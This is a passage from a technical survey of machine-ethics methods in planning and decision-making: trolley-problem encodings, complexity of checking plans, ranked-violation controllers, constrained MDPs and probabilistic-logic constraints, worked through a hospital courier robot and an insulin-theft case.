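Deontology here means the view that acts are right or wrong in themselves, whatever their effects. The Asimovian test is named after Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to harm people or to let harm happen through inaction. Any plan that passes the Asimovian test also passes do-no-harm, because the replays used for do-no-harm are among the other courses of action that the Asimovian test considers.

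The do-no-harm test has to replay the plan without each possible subset of its actions, because skipping actions only one at a time or all at once can miss harm the plan causes. Suppose a bad fact holds at the start, the first action removes it and the second brings it back. Skipping both actions would leave the bad fact in place, but skipping only the second would avoid it, so the plan fails the test. Or suppose a plan in a larger building takes the courier into the ward twice. Skipping either visit leaves the other, so only a replay without both shows that the plan caused the entry.

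A fact m is also defined exactly as a *means* to a goal fact e if e holds after the plan but not after some replay that deletes m from the effects of one or more actions. The evaluator must again try subsets of the actions, because deleting m from a single action or from all of them can fail to show that m matters. If a plan switches on a lamp and lights a candle to make an object visible, the object stays visible until the replay deletes the light from both actions. If a plan presses a toggle switch twice, deleting both presses leaves the lamp's final state unchanged, so the replay must delete only one to show that pressing makes a difference.

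A plan can pass do-no-harm and still fail do-no-instrumental-harm, even though the second test allows harmful side effects. In an example constructed by Lindner and colleagues, an outside event would produce the harm anyway, so the plan passes do-no-harm. But the plan would not reach its goal if the agent's action lost its harmful effect, so the harm counts as a means and the plan fails do-no-instrumental-harm.

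### The switch and the footbridge

Moral philosophers use two versions of the trolley problem to separate such principles. In the first, a runaway tram will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever, which sends it onto a side track where it will kill one. In the second, the only way to stop the tram is to push a big man off a footbridge onto the track. Lindner and colleagues model the two cases as follows:

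```
SWITCH
  start     everyone alive, tram at start, lever right
  goal      the five alive
  pull      the lever changes sides                     u(pull) = 0
  advance   outside event at steps 1 and 2:
            tram at start  → tram takes the track set by the lever
            tram on right  → the five die
            tram on left   → the one dies

FOOTBRIDGE
  start     the man on the bridge, the five alive
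  goal      the five alive
  push      the man is dead on the track                u(push) = −1
  advance   outside event at step 1:
            man still on the bridge → the five die

BOTH        the five: alive 5, dead −5      the one: alive 1, dead −1
```

In both cases, acting gives a final utility of 5 − 1 = 4, and doing nothing gives 1 − 5 = −4. Lindner and colleagues give all the verdicts on pulling and pushing and half of those on doing nothing. The remaining verdicts follow from the definitions.

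| Test | Switch: pull | Switch: do nothing | Footbridge: push | Footbridge: do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| Utilitarian | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| Do-no-harm | fails | passes | fails | passes |
| Asimovian | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| Double effect | passes | fails | fails | fails |

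The Asimovian test permits neither choice, because whoever dies would have survived under the other. The utilitarian verdicts depend on which states count as "reachable". Everyone is alive in the initial state, which has a utility of 6, so neither choice would pass if that state counted. Lindner and colleagues exclude it because the tram will advance whatever the agent does.

Many people think it is permissible to pull the lever but not to push the man, and three tests give the same results. The deontological test does so only because the modeller gave pushing a utility of −1 and pulling a utility of 0. The do-no-instrumental-harm test relies on the causal structure. The five would still live if pulling the lever did not lead to the one man's death, but the tram would reach them if pushing did not leave the big man dead on the track. Double effect rejects the push on both grounds, and a program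 can report them as its reasons.

Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, tested whether such reasons help people predict a robot's judgements. Their 245 participants read a robot's verdict on the switch case, with a one-sentence reason based on deontology, utilitarianism or do-no-harm, and then rated the robot's likely judgement of the footbridge case. Those who read the utilitarian reason thought the robot more likely to approve of pushing than the other two groups did. Participants evidently picked up the principle, though the study covers only one pair of dilemmas.

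In the courier example, the final state doesn't record the route, so the modeller again needs the permanent fact *entered*. If *entered* has utility −1, at(R) has utility 5 and everything else has utility 0, the short route ends with a total of 4 and the detour with 5. The utilitarian, do-no-harm and Asimovian tests then all reject the short route. In the do-no-harm replay without the move into the ward, the second move is inapplicable, so the robot stays in the pharmacy and never enters W. The deontological test accepts the short route unless the modeller marks move(P, W) as bad, which has the same effect as deleting the action.

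Do-no-instrumental-harm also permits the plan, because the robot would still reach the room if its entry left no trace. Double effect permits it too, even though a harmless detour is available, because none of its conditions compares the plan with an alternative. These two tests, which derive the popular trolley verdicts from causal structure, are therefore poor encodings of Rule 1.

### The cost of checking a finished plan

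Lindner and colleagues also prove how hard it is to check a plan that a planner has already found.

| Test | What the checker has to search | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | The actions in the plan | Polynomial time |
| Do-no-harm | Subsets of the plan's actions | co-NP-complete |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm, double effect | Subsets of the plan's harmful effects | co-NP-complete |
| Utilitarian | All reachable states | PSPACE-complete |
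| Asimovian | All courses of action, for each harm | PSPACE-complete |

For the deontological test, the checker reads the plan once and looks up each action's utility. The do-no-harm test is in co-NP, which means that every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can verify quickly. Here the proof is one replay of the plan, with some actions skipped, in which a harm disappears. A "yes" requires that no such replay exists, and a plan with n actions has 2^n subsets to consider. If P ≠ NP, as is widely conjectured, no checker can be fast on every plan. Lindner and colleagues prove this by translating the problem of whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula into a plan. The plan sets each variable to true, so skipping some of those actions amounts to choosing values, and a harm at the end is avoidable exactly when some choice satisfies the formula.

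PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Deciding whether a classical planning problem has any plan at all is PSPACE-complete, and the utilitarian test is equally hard because it can be used to answer that question. Suppose we add two good facts, each worth 1, to any planning problem. The agent can achieve the first at any time but the second only after reaching the original goal. A plan that achieves just the first is then permissible exactly when the original problem has no solution. For the Asimovian test, the checker can take each harm in turn and use a planner to search for any way to avoid it.

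In *Moral Planning*, a student project at Freiburg, Benninger (2018) measured how much time the do-no-harm check takes. He used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes crates onto marked squares, and added a cat that the player can run over and a train that can hit a crate. In one puzzle, ordinary A* search found a five-step plan that killed the cat. A version that checked each candidate plan for avoidable harm went through 1,638 candidates and returned a harmless 22-step plan in 0.2 seconds. On the next puzzle, identical except for an unavoidable train crash, that version took 851 seconds.

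The checker can quickly reject a plan that kills the cat, because the cat survives in the first replay, where the player does nothing. It can also quickly accept a plan whose final state contains no harm. But if the crash happens in every outcome, the checker has to confirm that no subset of the plan's steps would have prevented it, and a 22-step plan has 2^22 = 4,194,304 subsets.

Krarup and colleagues avoid the replays by simplifying the definition of causing. In their version, a plan causes a bad fact p if p holds at the end and some action in the plan has p as an effect. A compiler can then add a monitor atom *produced p* and extend the goal with ¬p ∨ ¬produced p, so that an ordinary planner generates only permissible plans. For the deontological test, the compiler deletes the bad actions. The utilitarian test still takes a lot of computation, because it calls a planner on each set of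 facts, from the highest utility downwards, until one is reachable, and n facts have 2^n such sets.

Because this simplified formalism has no outside events, the lever has to kill the man directly, as an effect of *pull*. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) criticises other work for modelling the trolley problem this way, since it makes pulling a lever much the same as shooting someone. The paper recommends that the lever affect only the trolley's movement, as in the 2019 model.

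### What the modeller decides

All six tests take the utilities as given. Jones and Wray (2024), in *Toward Constraint Compliant Goal Formulation and Planning*, show how much a robot's behaviour can depend on them. Their robot patrols a warehouse and should avoid entering a square with a person in it. They encode this norm either as a ban on the move or as a penalty added to its cost, though the norm doesn't determine the size of the penalty. In one example, going around the person costs 4 and going straight through costs 2 plus the penalty. The robot goes through if the penalty is 1 and around if it is 3. In a harder layout, it avoids people only if the penalty exceeds 8.

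A language model can propose the values to include in a planning model. In *Principles2Plan* (2025), a language model turns general principles into concrete ethical rules for a planning problem. The user corrects and ranks the rules, and the system displays the resulting plan beside one made without them. The user still has to notice bad rules, and needs some knowledge of PDDL to review the code.

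The choice of facts can matter as much as the numbers. In the footbridge model, "dead on the track" is a single value. If the modeller splits it into two facts, *on the track* and *dead*, and anything on the track stops the tram, then deleting *dead* from the effects of the push no longer endangers the five. The death becomes a side effect, and pushing passes do-no-instrumental-harm. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and the formal definition does not solve it because the result still depends on how the modeller chooses the variables.

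Replays also leave outside events in place, so they can miss harm that an outside event would have caused anyway. Sarmiento and colleagues describe a factory whose wastewater makes a village's water undrinkable. Hours later, a second factory discharges wastewater that would have done the same. If only one factory had stayed idle, the village would still have lost its water, so neither factory counts as a cause under the usual "but for" test. Skipping subsets of actions solves this when both discharges belong to one plan. But if the second discharge is an outside event, every replay of the first factory's plan ends with the same harm, and the plan passes do-no-harm. Sarmiento and colleagues prefer the NESS test from tort law, under which a cause is a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result. Under this test, the first factory is the cause here, and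 both factories are causes if they discharge at the same time.

The means test has a similar gap, because it deletes only the effects of the agent's actions. If the side track loops back toward the five and only the one man's body stops the tram, his death is an effect of the tram's advance, not of *pull*. The test therefore has nothing to delete and treats the death as a side effect.

Do-no-harm can also err in the other direction. In one of Benninger's puzzles, the player has to push either of two crates onto a marked square, and one of the crates is on the railway track from the start. One plan is to move right twice and push the other crate upwards. If a replay skips the first step, the player ends up one square short and pushes the crate that is on the track instead, which prevents a crash. The definition therefore rejects the plan, although the player did nothing to cause the crash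 and standing still would have passed the test. Benninger regards this rejection as correct, but it blurs the distinction between causing harm and allowing it, which the principle depends on.

The planner's verdict on this puzzle also depends on how the actions are written. If each action includes its squares, as in "move from square 2 to square 3", the shortened plan is not applicable and the planner accepts the original. If the actions are written only as "move right", the planner finds the replay and rejects the original plan. Rewriting the actions in this way increased the puzzle's translation time from 0.07 to 32.9 seconds.

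The modeller must also decide whether to allow temporary harm. Do-no-harm considers only the final state, so it lets an agent cause a harm and repair it later. Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb condition forbids this. To rule out temporary harm under do-no-harm, the modeller can add facts that become true when a harm occurs and stay true, as *entered* does.

Finally, every action in the model has a single certain outcome. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023) drops this assumption for single choices. An action is permissible if every course of events that may follow it is acceptable. If no action qualifies, the agent should pick the one with the highest probability of an acceptable course. If failing to deliver the medicine is also unacceptable, the courier should take the detour, which turns out well nine times in ten. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*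 (2025) extends moral evaluation to policies in an MDP, using several moral theories.

### Ranking plans by their worst violation

An agent that finds no permissible plan may still have to act. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, describes a controller for an unmanned aircraft designed for this situation. The aircraft normally follows plans that comply with the Rules of the Air. If none applies, or those it has tried have failed, a separate planner generates new plans and labels each one with the ethical concerns it risks violating. Each concern has a rank, with higher numbers for worse violations.

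The agent compares two plans by their most serious violations and prefers the plan whose worst violation has the lower rank. If the worst ranks are equal, it prefers the plan with fewer violations at that rank, and if those are equal too, it looks at the next rank down. In one scenario the brakes fail as the aircraft lines up for take-off:

| Option | Concerns at risk, with ranks |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Damage to own aircraft (1), collision with runway lights (2) |
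| Turn right | Damage to own aircraft (1), collision with a person (3) |
| Continue straight on | Collision with a manned aircraft (4) |

The agent turns left, because its worst risk then has rank 2. Under this ordering, no number of lesser violations outweighs a more serious one, whereas adding up the ranks would make turning right and continuing straight equally bad, at 4 each.

Dennis and colleagues verified the agent in another scenario, in which an intruding aircraft may appear or disappear at any time. They used model checking, a method that explores every possible run of a program. They proved that whenever the agent chose a plan that violated some concern, every untried alternative violated one at least as serious. Each proof covered 54 states and took less than half a minute. A later article, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues,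 2016), qualifies the guarantee by saying that the agent chooses the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs".

The guarantee also depends on the ranks. The program printed for the brake scenario lists them in reverse, with 4 for the agent's own aircraft and 1 for the manned one, which would send the agent straight on. This is probably a misprint, since the agent is said to turn left. Model checking would catch such an error only if whoever wrote the property being checked had put the concerns in the intended order.

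Lindner and colleagues object that this approach only looks deontological. They argue that it is consequentialist because it judges plans by their ultimate consequences, and that it doesn't distinguish causing harm from using harm as a means. The second objection is right, since pulling the lever and pushing the man would both be labelled "harm to people" and the ranking couldn't separate them. The first is only partly right. Dennis and colleagues define a violation as an observable outcome, but their concerns include a rule about conduct, that an aircraft should turn right to avoid a collision. The ordering works equally well for forbidden acts and bad results.

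A more practical weakness is that the agent's labels record which rules are at risk but not how likely a violation is. This matters in the uncertain version of the courier problem, where the hard constraints left no plan. Suppose Rule 1 has rank 2 and Rule 2 has rank 1. Walking through the ward and notifying the nurse violates only Rule 1. The detour risks violating Rule 1 too, because the robot may slip into the ward on the way from A to B. It also risks violating Rule 2, because a robot that follows a fixed plan would then get stuck in the ward without sending a notice. The two plans tie at rank 2, and the detour is worse at rank 1. The agent would therefore disturb the patients on every delivery to avoid a one-in-ten chance of an unreported entry.

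## Rewards, penalties and probability limits on a policy

When a courier that follows a policy slips into the ward, it moves on to R and delivers the medicine instead of getting stuck. The designer still has to express Rule 1, and can do so by subtracting a penalty from the reward, limiting an expected cost, or requiring a logical formula to hold with a set probability. The calculations below leave out Rule 2.

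### Subtracting a penalty from the reward

Suppose every action costs the courier 1 and every entry into W costs a further k. The equation for V(s) given earlier for MDPs, known as the Bellman equation, then shows which route is better. Each delivery ends, so we can set the discount factor γ to 1 and work backwards from the room:

```
V(R) = 0
V(C) = −1
V(B) = −2
V(W) = −1
V(A) = −1 − 0.1k + 0.9·V(B) + 0.1·V(W) = −2.9 − 0.1k
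V(P) = max( −1 − k + V(W),  −1 + V(A) )
     = max( −2 − k,  −3.9 − 0.1k )
```

Waiting at P only lengthens the trip, so it is never best. The short route takes 2 moves and always breaks Rule 1. The detour takes 4 moves, or 3 if the robot slips, which averages 3.9, and it breaks Rule 1 with probability 0.1. If breaking Rule 1 carries a penalty of k moves, the two routes are equally good when 0.9k = 1.9. The robot therefore takes the detour if k is above about 2.11 and the short route through the ward if k is below that.

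That threshold depends on the lengths of the corridors, not on how bad it is to wake patients. If building work adds three moves between B and C, the detour averages 6.6 moves and the threshold rises to about 5.11. A robot with a penalty of 3 then starts going through the ward, although nobody has changed the rule. A very large penalty avoids this but can make the robot decline every job. With the original corridors, this happens at any penalty above 161 if a delivery is worth 20 and declining a job scores 0, because even on the detour, the moves and the one-in-ten risk of the penalty together outweigh the delivery.

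Dargasz (2025) observes in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* that using rewards to instil ethical behaviour fits a consequentialist view, in which actions are right or wrong only because of their consequences. For Rule 1, this means the robot may enter the ward whenever the time saved is worth more than the penalty.

### Limiting an expected cost

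A constrained MDP represents the task and the rule with separate functions. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it with a reward function r and a second function c for the cost of violations. The agent maximises the expected total reward J_r(π) among the policies whose expected total cost J_c(π) is at most a limit d. For the courier, c is 1 for each entry into the ward. The robot can enter at most once per delivery, so the expected number of entries equals the probability of breaking Rule 1.

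A linear program finds the best policy. Its variables are *occupancy measures*: μ(s, a) is the expected number of times that the agent performs action a in state s. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, set out the program for an ordinary MDP, and the cost limit adds one line:

```
maximise    Σ μ(s, a) · r(s, a)
subject to  Σ_a μ(s', a) = start(s') + γ · Σ T(s, a, s') · μ(s, a)   for every s'
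            Σ μ(s, a) · c(s, a) ≤ d
            μ(s, a) ≥ 0
```

Here start(s') is the probability of starting in s'. With γ = 1, the first constraint requires the agent to act in a state as often as it starts or arrives there. The policy then chooses action a in state s with probability μ(s, a) divided by the sum of μ(s, ·) over all actions.

For the courier, only the choice at the pharmacy matters. Let x be the share of deliveries that go straight into the ward and y the share that set out on the detour. If the limit is 0.2, the program reduces to

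```
minimise    2x + 3.9y
subject to  x + y = 1
            x + 0.1y ≤ 0.2
            x, y ≥ 0
```

The solution is x = 1/9 and y = 8/9. Under the optimal policy, the robot goes through the ward on purpose one time in nine and averages about 3.69 moves per delivery.

This policy is random in only one state. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that, for limits on long-run averages, an agent with K constraints never needs to randomise in more than K states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves a similar bound for discounted totals. *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) uses results from Altman's 1999 book on the subject to show that some random policy based only on the current state does at least as well as any policy that uses the whole history.

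The limit and the penalty are connected through the Lagrangian form of the problem:

```
min over λ ≥ 0 of  max over π of  [ J_r(π) − λ · (J_c(π) − d) ]
```

The multiplier λ acts as a penalty per violation. For the courier with a limit of 0.2, it equals 19/9, the threshold of about 2.11 found above. At exactly that penalty, the ward, the detour and every mixture of them are equally good, and the one-in-nine mixture is selected only because of the limit. At any other value, the solution to the penalised problem is a pure route. So whatever k the designer chose, the robot could have used up the limit of 0.2 exactly only by luck in breaking a tie.

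Many constrained MDPs discount costs as well as rewards, so the limit no longer applies to the probability of a violation. With γ = 0.9, a violation on the second move counts as 0.9 of one on the first, and a violation after fifty moves counts as about 0.005. A designer who wants late violations to matter as much as early ones needs to leave the cost undiscounted.

If the limit is 0.05, no policy that always delivers can meet it, because even the detour enters the ward one time in ten. The program then has no solution, which shows the designer that the rule and the task conflict. If delivery is optional and only earns a reward, the robot can meet the limit by taking the detour on half its jobs and staying in the pharmacy on the rest. The probability of entry is then exactly 0.05, but half the patients get no medicine.

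### Breaking a rule at random

A hospital might accept the one-in-nine policy because it meets the hospital's limit of 0.2 and gets medicine to the patient in R sooner. A patient who wakes up also does not care whether the robot slipped or took a short cut. But the designer may have meant the limit as a margin for accidents, whereas the linear program uses any spare margin to save time. Suppose the hospital lays a new floor that halves the chance of slipping to 0.05. Under the new optimal policy, the robot goes through the ward on purpose in 3 deliveries out of 19, or about one in six. The total rate of entries stays at 0.2, so the safer floor does not make patients any less likely to be woken.

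To prevent this, the designer can add the constraint μ(P, move to W) = 0, which rules out deliberate entries so that the limit covers only slips. This constraint has the same effect as deleting the action from a classical problem.

Other objections concern randomness itself. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that randomly changes lanes, and argues that deterministic policies are more predictable. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) likewise describes random actions as often prohibitive in safety-critical settings. For the courier, though, randomness seems the lesser problem. A robot that used a counter to go through the ward on every ninth delivery would be perfectly predictable and have the same averages, but it would still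 be breaking the rule on purpose.

If the designer requires a deterministic policy that looks only at the robot's location, the choice is between the two pure routes:

| Limit on entering W | Deliberate entries, random policy | Average moves, random policy | Average moves, deterministic policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | no solution | no solution | no solution |
| 0.1 | none | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 9 | 3.69 | 3.9 |
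| 0.5 | 4 in 9 | 3.06 | 3.9 |
| 0.9 | 8 in 9 | 2.21 | 3.9 |
| 1 | all | 2 | 2 |

At a limit of 0.2, a deterministic policy takes about a fifth of a move more per delivery than a randomised one and disturbs half as many nights, which seems worthwhile. But it is also insensitive to the limit. Every value from 0.1 to just below 1 gives the detour, and at 1 the robot switches to the ward for every delivery. Finding the best deterministic policy is also NP-hard in larger problems. With continuous states and actions, however, deterministic policies are sufficient, according to the 2024 paper on continuous spaces.

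A designer can choose a stricter limit than one on the average. McMahan distinguishes expectation constraints from *almost-sure* constraints, under which no possible run may end over budget, and *anytime* constraints, under which no run may exceed the budget at any moment. The last two differ when an agent can earn back some of its budget. A car that refuels at the end of a trip may finish within its fuel budget but could still have run out on the way. Choosing actions at random offers no advantage under these stricter guarantees. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) explains why for a guarantee that must hold at every step. Mixing a violating action with a safe one can bring the average within the limit, but the violation still occurs whenever the agent picks the violating action. For the courier, an almost-sure budget of zero entries rules out both routes, as the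 hard constraints did once the model included the slip.

### Moral principles as constraints

Svegliato and colleagues use the constrained form as a general framework for ethical agents. They object to putting ethics into the reward because small changes in an objective can cause large changes in behaviour, and because one number then combines the task with values that may have no common unit. Instead, an MDP describes only the task, and an *ethical context* contains the moral information. A *moral principle* ρ is a function that classifies each whole policy as moral or immoral. The planner looks for the highest-value policy that ρ classifies as moral.

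They encode simplified versions of three ethical theories, each of which becomes a set of linear constraints on the occupancy measures:

| Theory | The designer supplies | A policy is moral if |
|---|---|---|
| Divine command theory | Forbidden states | none of its actions can lead to a forbidden state |
| Prima facie duties | Duties, a penalty for neglecting each, and a tolerance | its expected total penalty is within the tolerance |
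| Virtue ethics | Example runs by a moral exemplar | every action it takes is one that an exemplar took in the same state |

The version with prima facie duties is a constrained MDP with one cost. If staying out of W is a duty with a penalty of 1 and the tolerance is 0.2, this version gives the one-in-nine policy.

If W is a forbidden state, no policy that delivers the medicine is moral. Even a policy that keeps the robot in the pharmacy fails the definition, as every policy does, because the definition also covers states the robot never visits, and the only action at A may lead into the ward. The linear program accepts the policy of staying in the pharmacy because it constrains only actions that the agent has some chance of performing.

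The encoding of virtue ethics permits no action in a state where no exemplar has acted. Suppose the example runs show a nurse walking the detour without slipping, so none of them reaches W. The program then rejects the detour because it might lead to W. To avoid this, the designer would need to include examples of people recovering from mistakes.

Svegliato and colleagues tested the framework on a simulated self-driving car that travels between places in a city. On each road, pedestrian traffic is light with probability 0.8 and heavy with probability 0.2, and the car drives 10 miles per hour below, at or above the speed limit. They measured the *price of morality*, the largest loss of value in any state compared with an unconstrained car, as a percentage on three trips:

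| Constraint on the car | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden: high speed | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| Forbidden: high speed, or normal speed in heavy traffic | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Duties, tolerance 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Duties, tolerance 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
| Exemplars who drive cautiously | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Exemplars who also avoid highways and crowded places | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

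The cautious exemplars reduce the car's performance exactly as much as the longer list of forbidden states. The examples show normal speed in light traffic and low speed in heavy traffic, so they exclude the same fast driving. Here the loss depended on which speeds the designer ruled out, whether through divine commands or virtue. With the tolerance at 9, the car drives too fast on the first road with some probability when traffic is light, much as the courier sometimes enters the ward.

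In a user study, seven experts in planning and robotics programmed such a car in two ways, in random order. The car was allowed to commit certain minor speeding violations at most once in expectation, and was never allowed to drive at high speed in heavy traffic. When the experts defined duties and a tolerance, all their policies were optimal and had exactly one expected violation. When they edited the reward function instead, most of their policies either broke the requirements or were slower than necessary. Editing the reward function also took longer, 45 minutes on average compared with 24.

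The study is small, and its task favours the framework. "At most once in expectation" is already a limit on an expected cost, which the experts could enter directly as a tolerance. As with the courier, a penalty generally produces a pure policy that falls on one side of such a limit, so even a skilled designer may be unable to meet it exactly by changing rewards. The results show that such limits are easier to state directly than through rewards, but they don't show that the framework would help designers with a rule such as "never enter W", for which a large penalty or a deleted action works well.

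### Formulas that must hold with a set probability

A designer can also limit the probability that a run breaks a rule, instead of the expected number of violations. The two differ when an agent can break the rule more than once in a run. A robot that enters the ward twice on one delivery in ten, and never on the others, averages 0.2 entries per delivery, but its probability of breaking Rule 1 on a delivery is only 0.1. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) notes that a probability limit on a whole run depends on the full history, so standard methods do not apply directly. The paper enlarges the state to turn the problem into a constrained MDP. For the courier, it would be enough to add the permanent fact *entered* to the state and assign a cost only when that fact first becomes true.

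Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, write such requirements in PCTL, probabilistic computation tree logic. In this logic, the courier's rule could be

```
P≥0.8 [ ¬at(W) U at(R) ]
```

which means that, with probability at least 0.8, the robot stays out of the ward *until* it reaches the room. Because "until" requires the robot to arrive, a robot that waits in the pharmacy forever fails the test. The detour satisfies the formula with probability 0.9. If the designer raises the threshold to 0.95, no policy qualifies.

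Makarova and Abbas have in mind agents such as a home-care robot. Its reward encourages it to finish its tasks quickly, while social norms require breakfast to come after the shower on most days. They place the PCTL formula inside a deontic logic in which an agent ought to bring about whatever holds when it acts optimally under some utility function. This second utility remains implicit, and the algorithm works directly on the formula. It adapts *policy improvement*, a standard method for MDPs that changes one action at a time:

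1. Start with a policy that satisfies the formula with at least the required probability λ.
2. For each state s, compute the probability x(s) of satisfying the formula from there under the current policy.
3. For each action a in s, compute Y(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s') · x(s'), and keep the actions for which Y(s, a) ≥ λ. If the formula cannot be satisfied from s at all, keep every action.
4. Switch to the kept action with the highest value if this improves on the current one.
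5. Stop when a pass through all the states changes nothing.

Each switch improves the policy, and there are finitely many deterministic policies, so the process eventually stops at a local optimum, a policy that no permitted change in a single state can improve. A better policy may require changes in two states at once.

A test with a robot on a six-state grid shows how the algorithm can stop before it finds the best policy. The robot must reach a target with probability at least 0.3. From state s1, going east leads to the target, which gives a reward of 3 per step from then on. Going south leads to the target only half the time and otherwise to s4, from which the robot can go west to a place with a reward of 20 per step. The starting policy goes south from s1 but then east from s4, into a loop with no reward, and its value is 14.64. Changing only the action in s4 would give the best policy,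 with a value of 78.71. However, the algorithm comes to s1 first and switches it to east, which raises the value to 26.03. The robot then never visits s4, so changing the action there has no effect on the value. Going south again would help only if the action in s4 changed too, so the algorithm stops at 26.03.

To escape such traps, Makarova and Abbas let the algorithm pick a random permitted action with probability ε. In another test, the robot had to reach a goal while avoiding a hazard, with probability at least 0.85. At the best setting, ε = 0.4, the algorithm found the global optimum in 42 of 100 runs. They could identify the optimum because the grid is small enough to try every policy. Given unlimited time, the random version will find the best policy, but they concede that this is little more than brute force.

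The filter in step 3 has a more serious weakness. It compares λ with the probability of success from the state where the agent takes the action, but the constraint applies to the probability from the start. Suppose the courier has a shortcut from B that leads straight to R with probability 0.8 and into the ward with probability 0.2. The shortcut passes the filter because its probability of success from B is 0.8, and it saves time, so the algorithm switches to it. The probability of success from the pharmacy is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which violates the constraint. The proof that every switch preserves the constraint does not account for this case. The algorithm could avoid the error by recomputing the probability from the start state before it accepts a switch.

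Makarova and Abbas consider only deterministic policies because, they argue, one of these is optimal in many cases. Under a probability constraint, often no deterministic policy is optimal. At a threshold of 0.8, the best deterministic courier takes 3.9 moves on average, while the one-in-nine courier takes 3.69.

### Judging a policy by hindsight

All these methods may reject every policy, and the constrained ones need a numerical limit. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, by Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, introduces the *multi-moral MDP*, which replaces the reward with several moral theories, each with its own way of evaluating what happens. The designer can rank the theories or leave them equal. The planner compares policies by evaluating each decision in hindsight for every possible outcome, and it always returns the least objectionable policy.

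The main example is the lost insulin case. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own, and his next delivery is two hours away. He dies with probability 0.6 in each hour without insulin, so he survives the wait with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. His neighbour Carla has insulin, but Hal doesn't have permission to take it. If he steals it, both live with probability 0.6, only Hal dies with probability 0.15, only Carla dies with probability 0.15, and both die with probability 0.1.

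One theory is utilitarian and counts each death as −10. The expected utility of stealing is

```
0.6 · 0 + 0.15 · (−10) + 0.15 · (−10) + 0.1 · (−20) = −5
```

while waiting gives 0.84 · (−10) = −8.4, so this theory favours stealing. The other theory forbids stealing absolutely and favours waiting. If one theory outranks the other, its verdict prevails. If they are equal, the planner constructs an argument for each policy from each possible outcome, of the form "it was right to use this policy, and this is what happened". An argument for one policy *attacks* an argument for another under a given theory if two conditions hold. Its outcome must be better by that theory, and its policy must also have been the better choice in expectation. The second condition prevents mere bad luck from counting against a decision.

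| Policy | Outcome | Probability | Attacked under |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Hal survives | 0.16 | neither theory |
| Wait | Hal dies | 0.84 | utilitarianism |
| Steal | Both live | 0.60 | the ban on stealing |
| Steal | Only Hal dies | 0.15 | the ban on stealing |
| Steal | Only Carla dies | 0.15 | the ban on stealing |
| Steal | Both die | 0.10 | the ban on stealing |

A policy's *non-acceptability* is the probability of ending in an outcome whose argument is under attack. It is 0.84 for waiting and 1.0 for stealing, so Hal should wait, though he will probably die. Stealing scores higher because it violates the ban on theft in every outcome, whereas waiting sometimes turns out well. The printed formula, unlike the worked example, counts each attack separately. It would give stealing a score of 3.0, because three different outcomes of waiting attack each of stealing's arguments. Hal should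 still wait, but the score would depend on how finely the modeller divides the outcomes.

In a larger version of the case, the delivery is 200 minutes away, and Hal risks death with probability 0.6 every ten minutes. He may be caught on his way to Carla's house, and he can leave money for the insulin. Kolker and colleagues replaced the utilitarian theory with one theory covering only Hal's welfare and another covering only Carla's. When the two ranked equally, the planner reversed its verdict and chose to steal, with a non-acceptability of 0.109. Stealing improved Hal's expected utility from −10.21 to −8.93 and lowered Carla's from 0 to −1.10, so his gain was only slightly larger than her loss. When Carla's welfare ranked first, the planner chose to wait.

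Adding the ban on stealing, at equal rank, raised the non-acceptability to 0.237 but did not change the choice, probably because Hal rarely manages to steal anything. The ban can attack only outcomes in which a theft took place, and the increase of 0.128 equals the probability that he survives two time steps and is not caught (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8). In the two-hour case, Hal steals at once, so every outcome contains a theft. The method therefore adds less non-acceptability for a planned theft if the thief is likely to die first, which is odd for an absolute prohibition.

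The absolute version of Rule 1 does not keep the courier robot out of the ward. In the formal definition, an absolute theory has only two values, and a policy is in violation if it has any chance of breaking the rule. Both routes have some chance, so they are equally bad, and neither attacks the other. Kolker and colleagues break ties by the cost of the task, so the robot would take the short route through the ward on every delivery. If the modeller instead gives each entry a utility of −1, the detour has an expected utility of −0.1, against −1 for the short route. The detour's successful outcome then attacks the short route and nothing attacks the detour, so the robot takes it.

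The extension with task costs also limits an expected cost, but it does so to keep moral considerations from preventing the agent from completing its task. Without the limit, an ethical investment manager might donate to charity until the business was bankrupt. Kolker and colleagues set a budget for the expected cost of reaching the goal, discard every policy that exceeds it and choose the least objectionable of the rest. They recommend the method only for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny, because a policy can have exponentially many outcomes and the planner has to compare the arguments from all of them.

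## What plans and policies can each express

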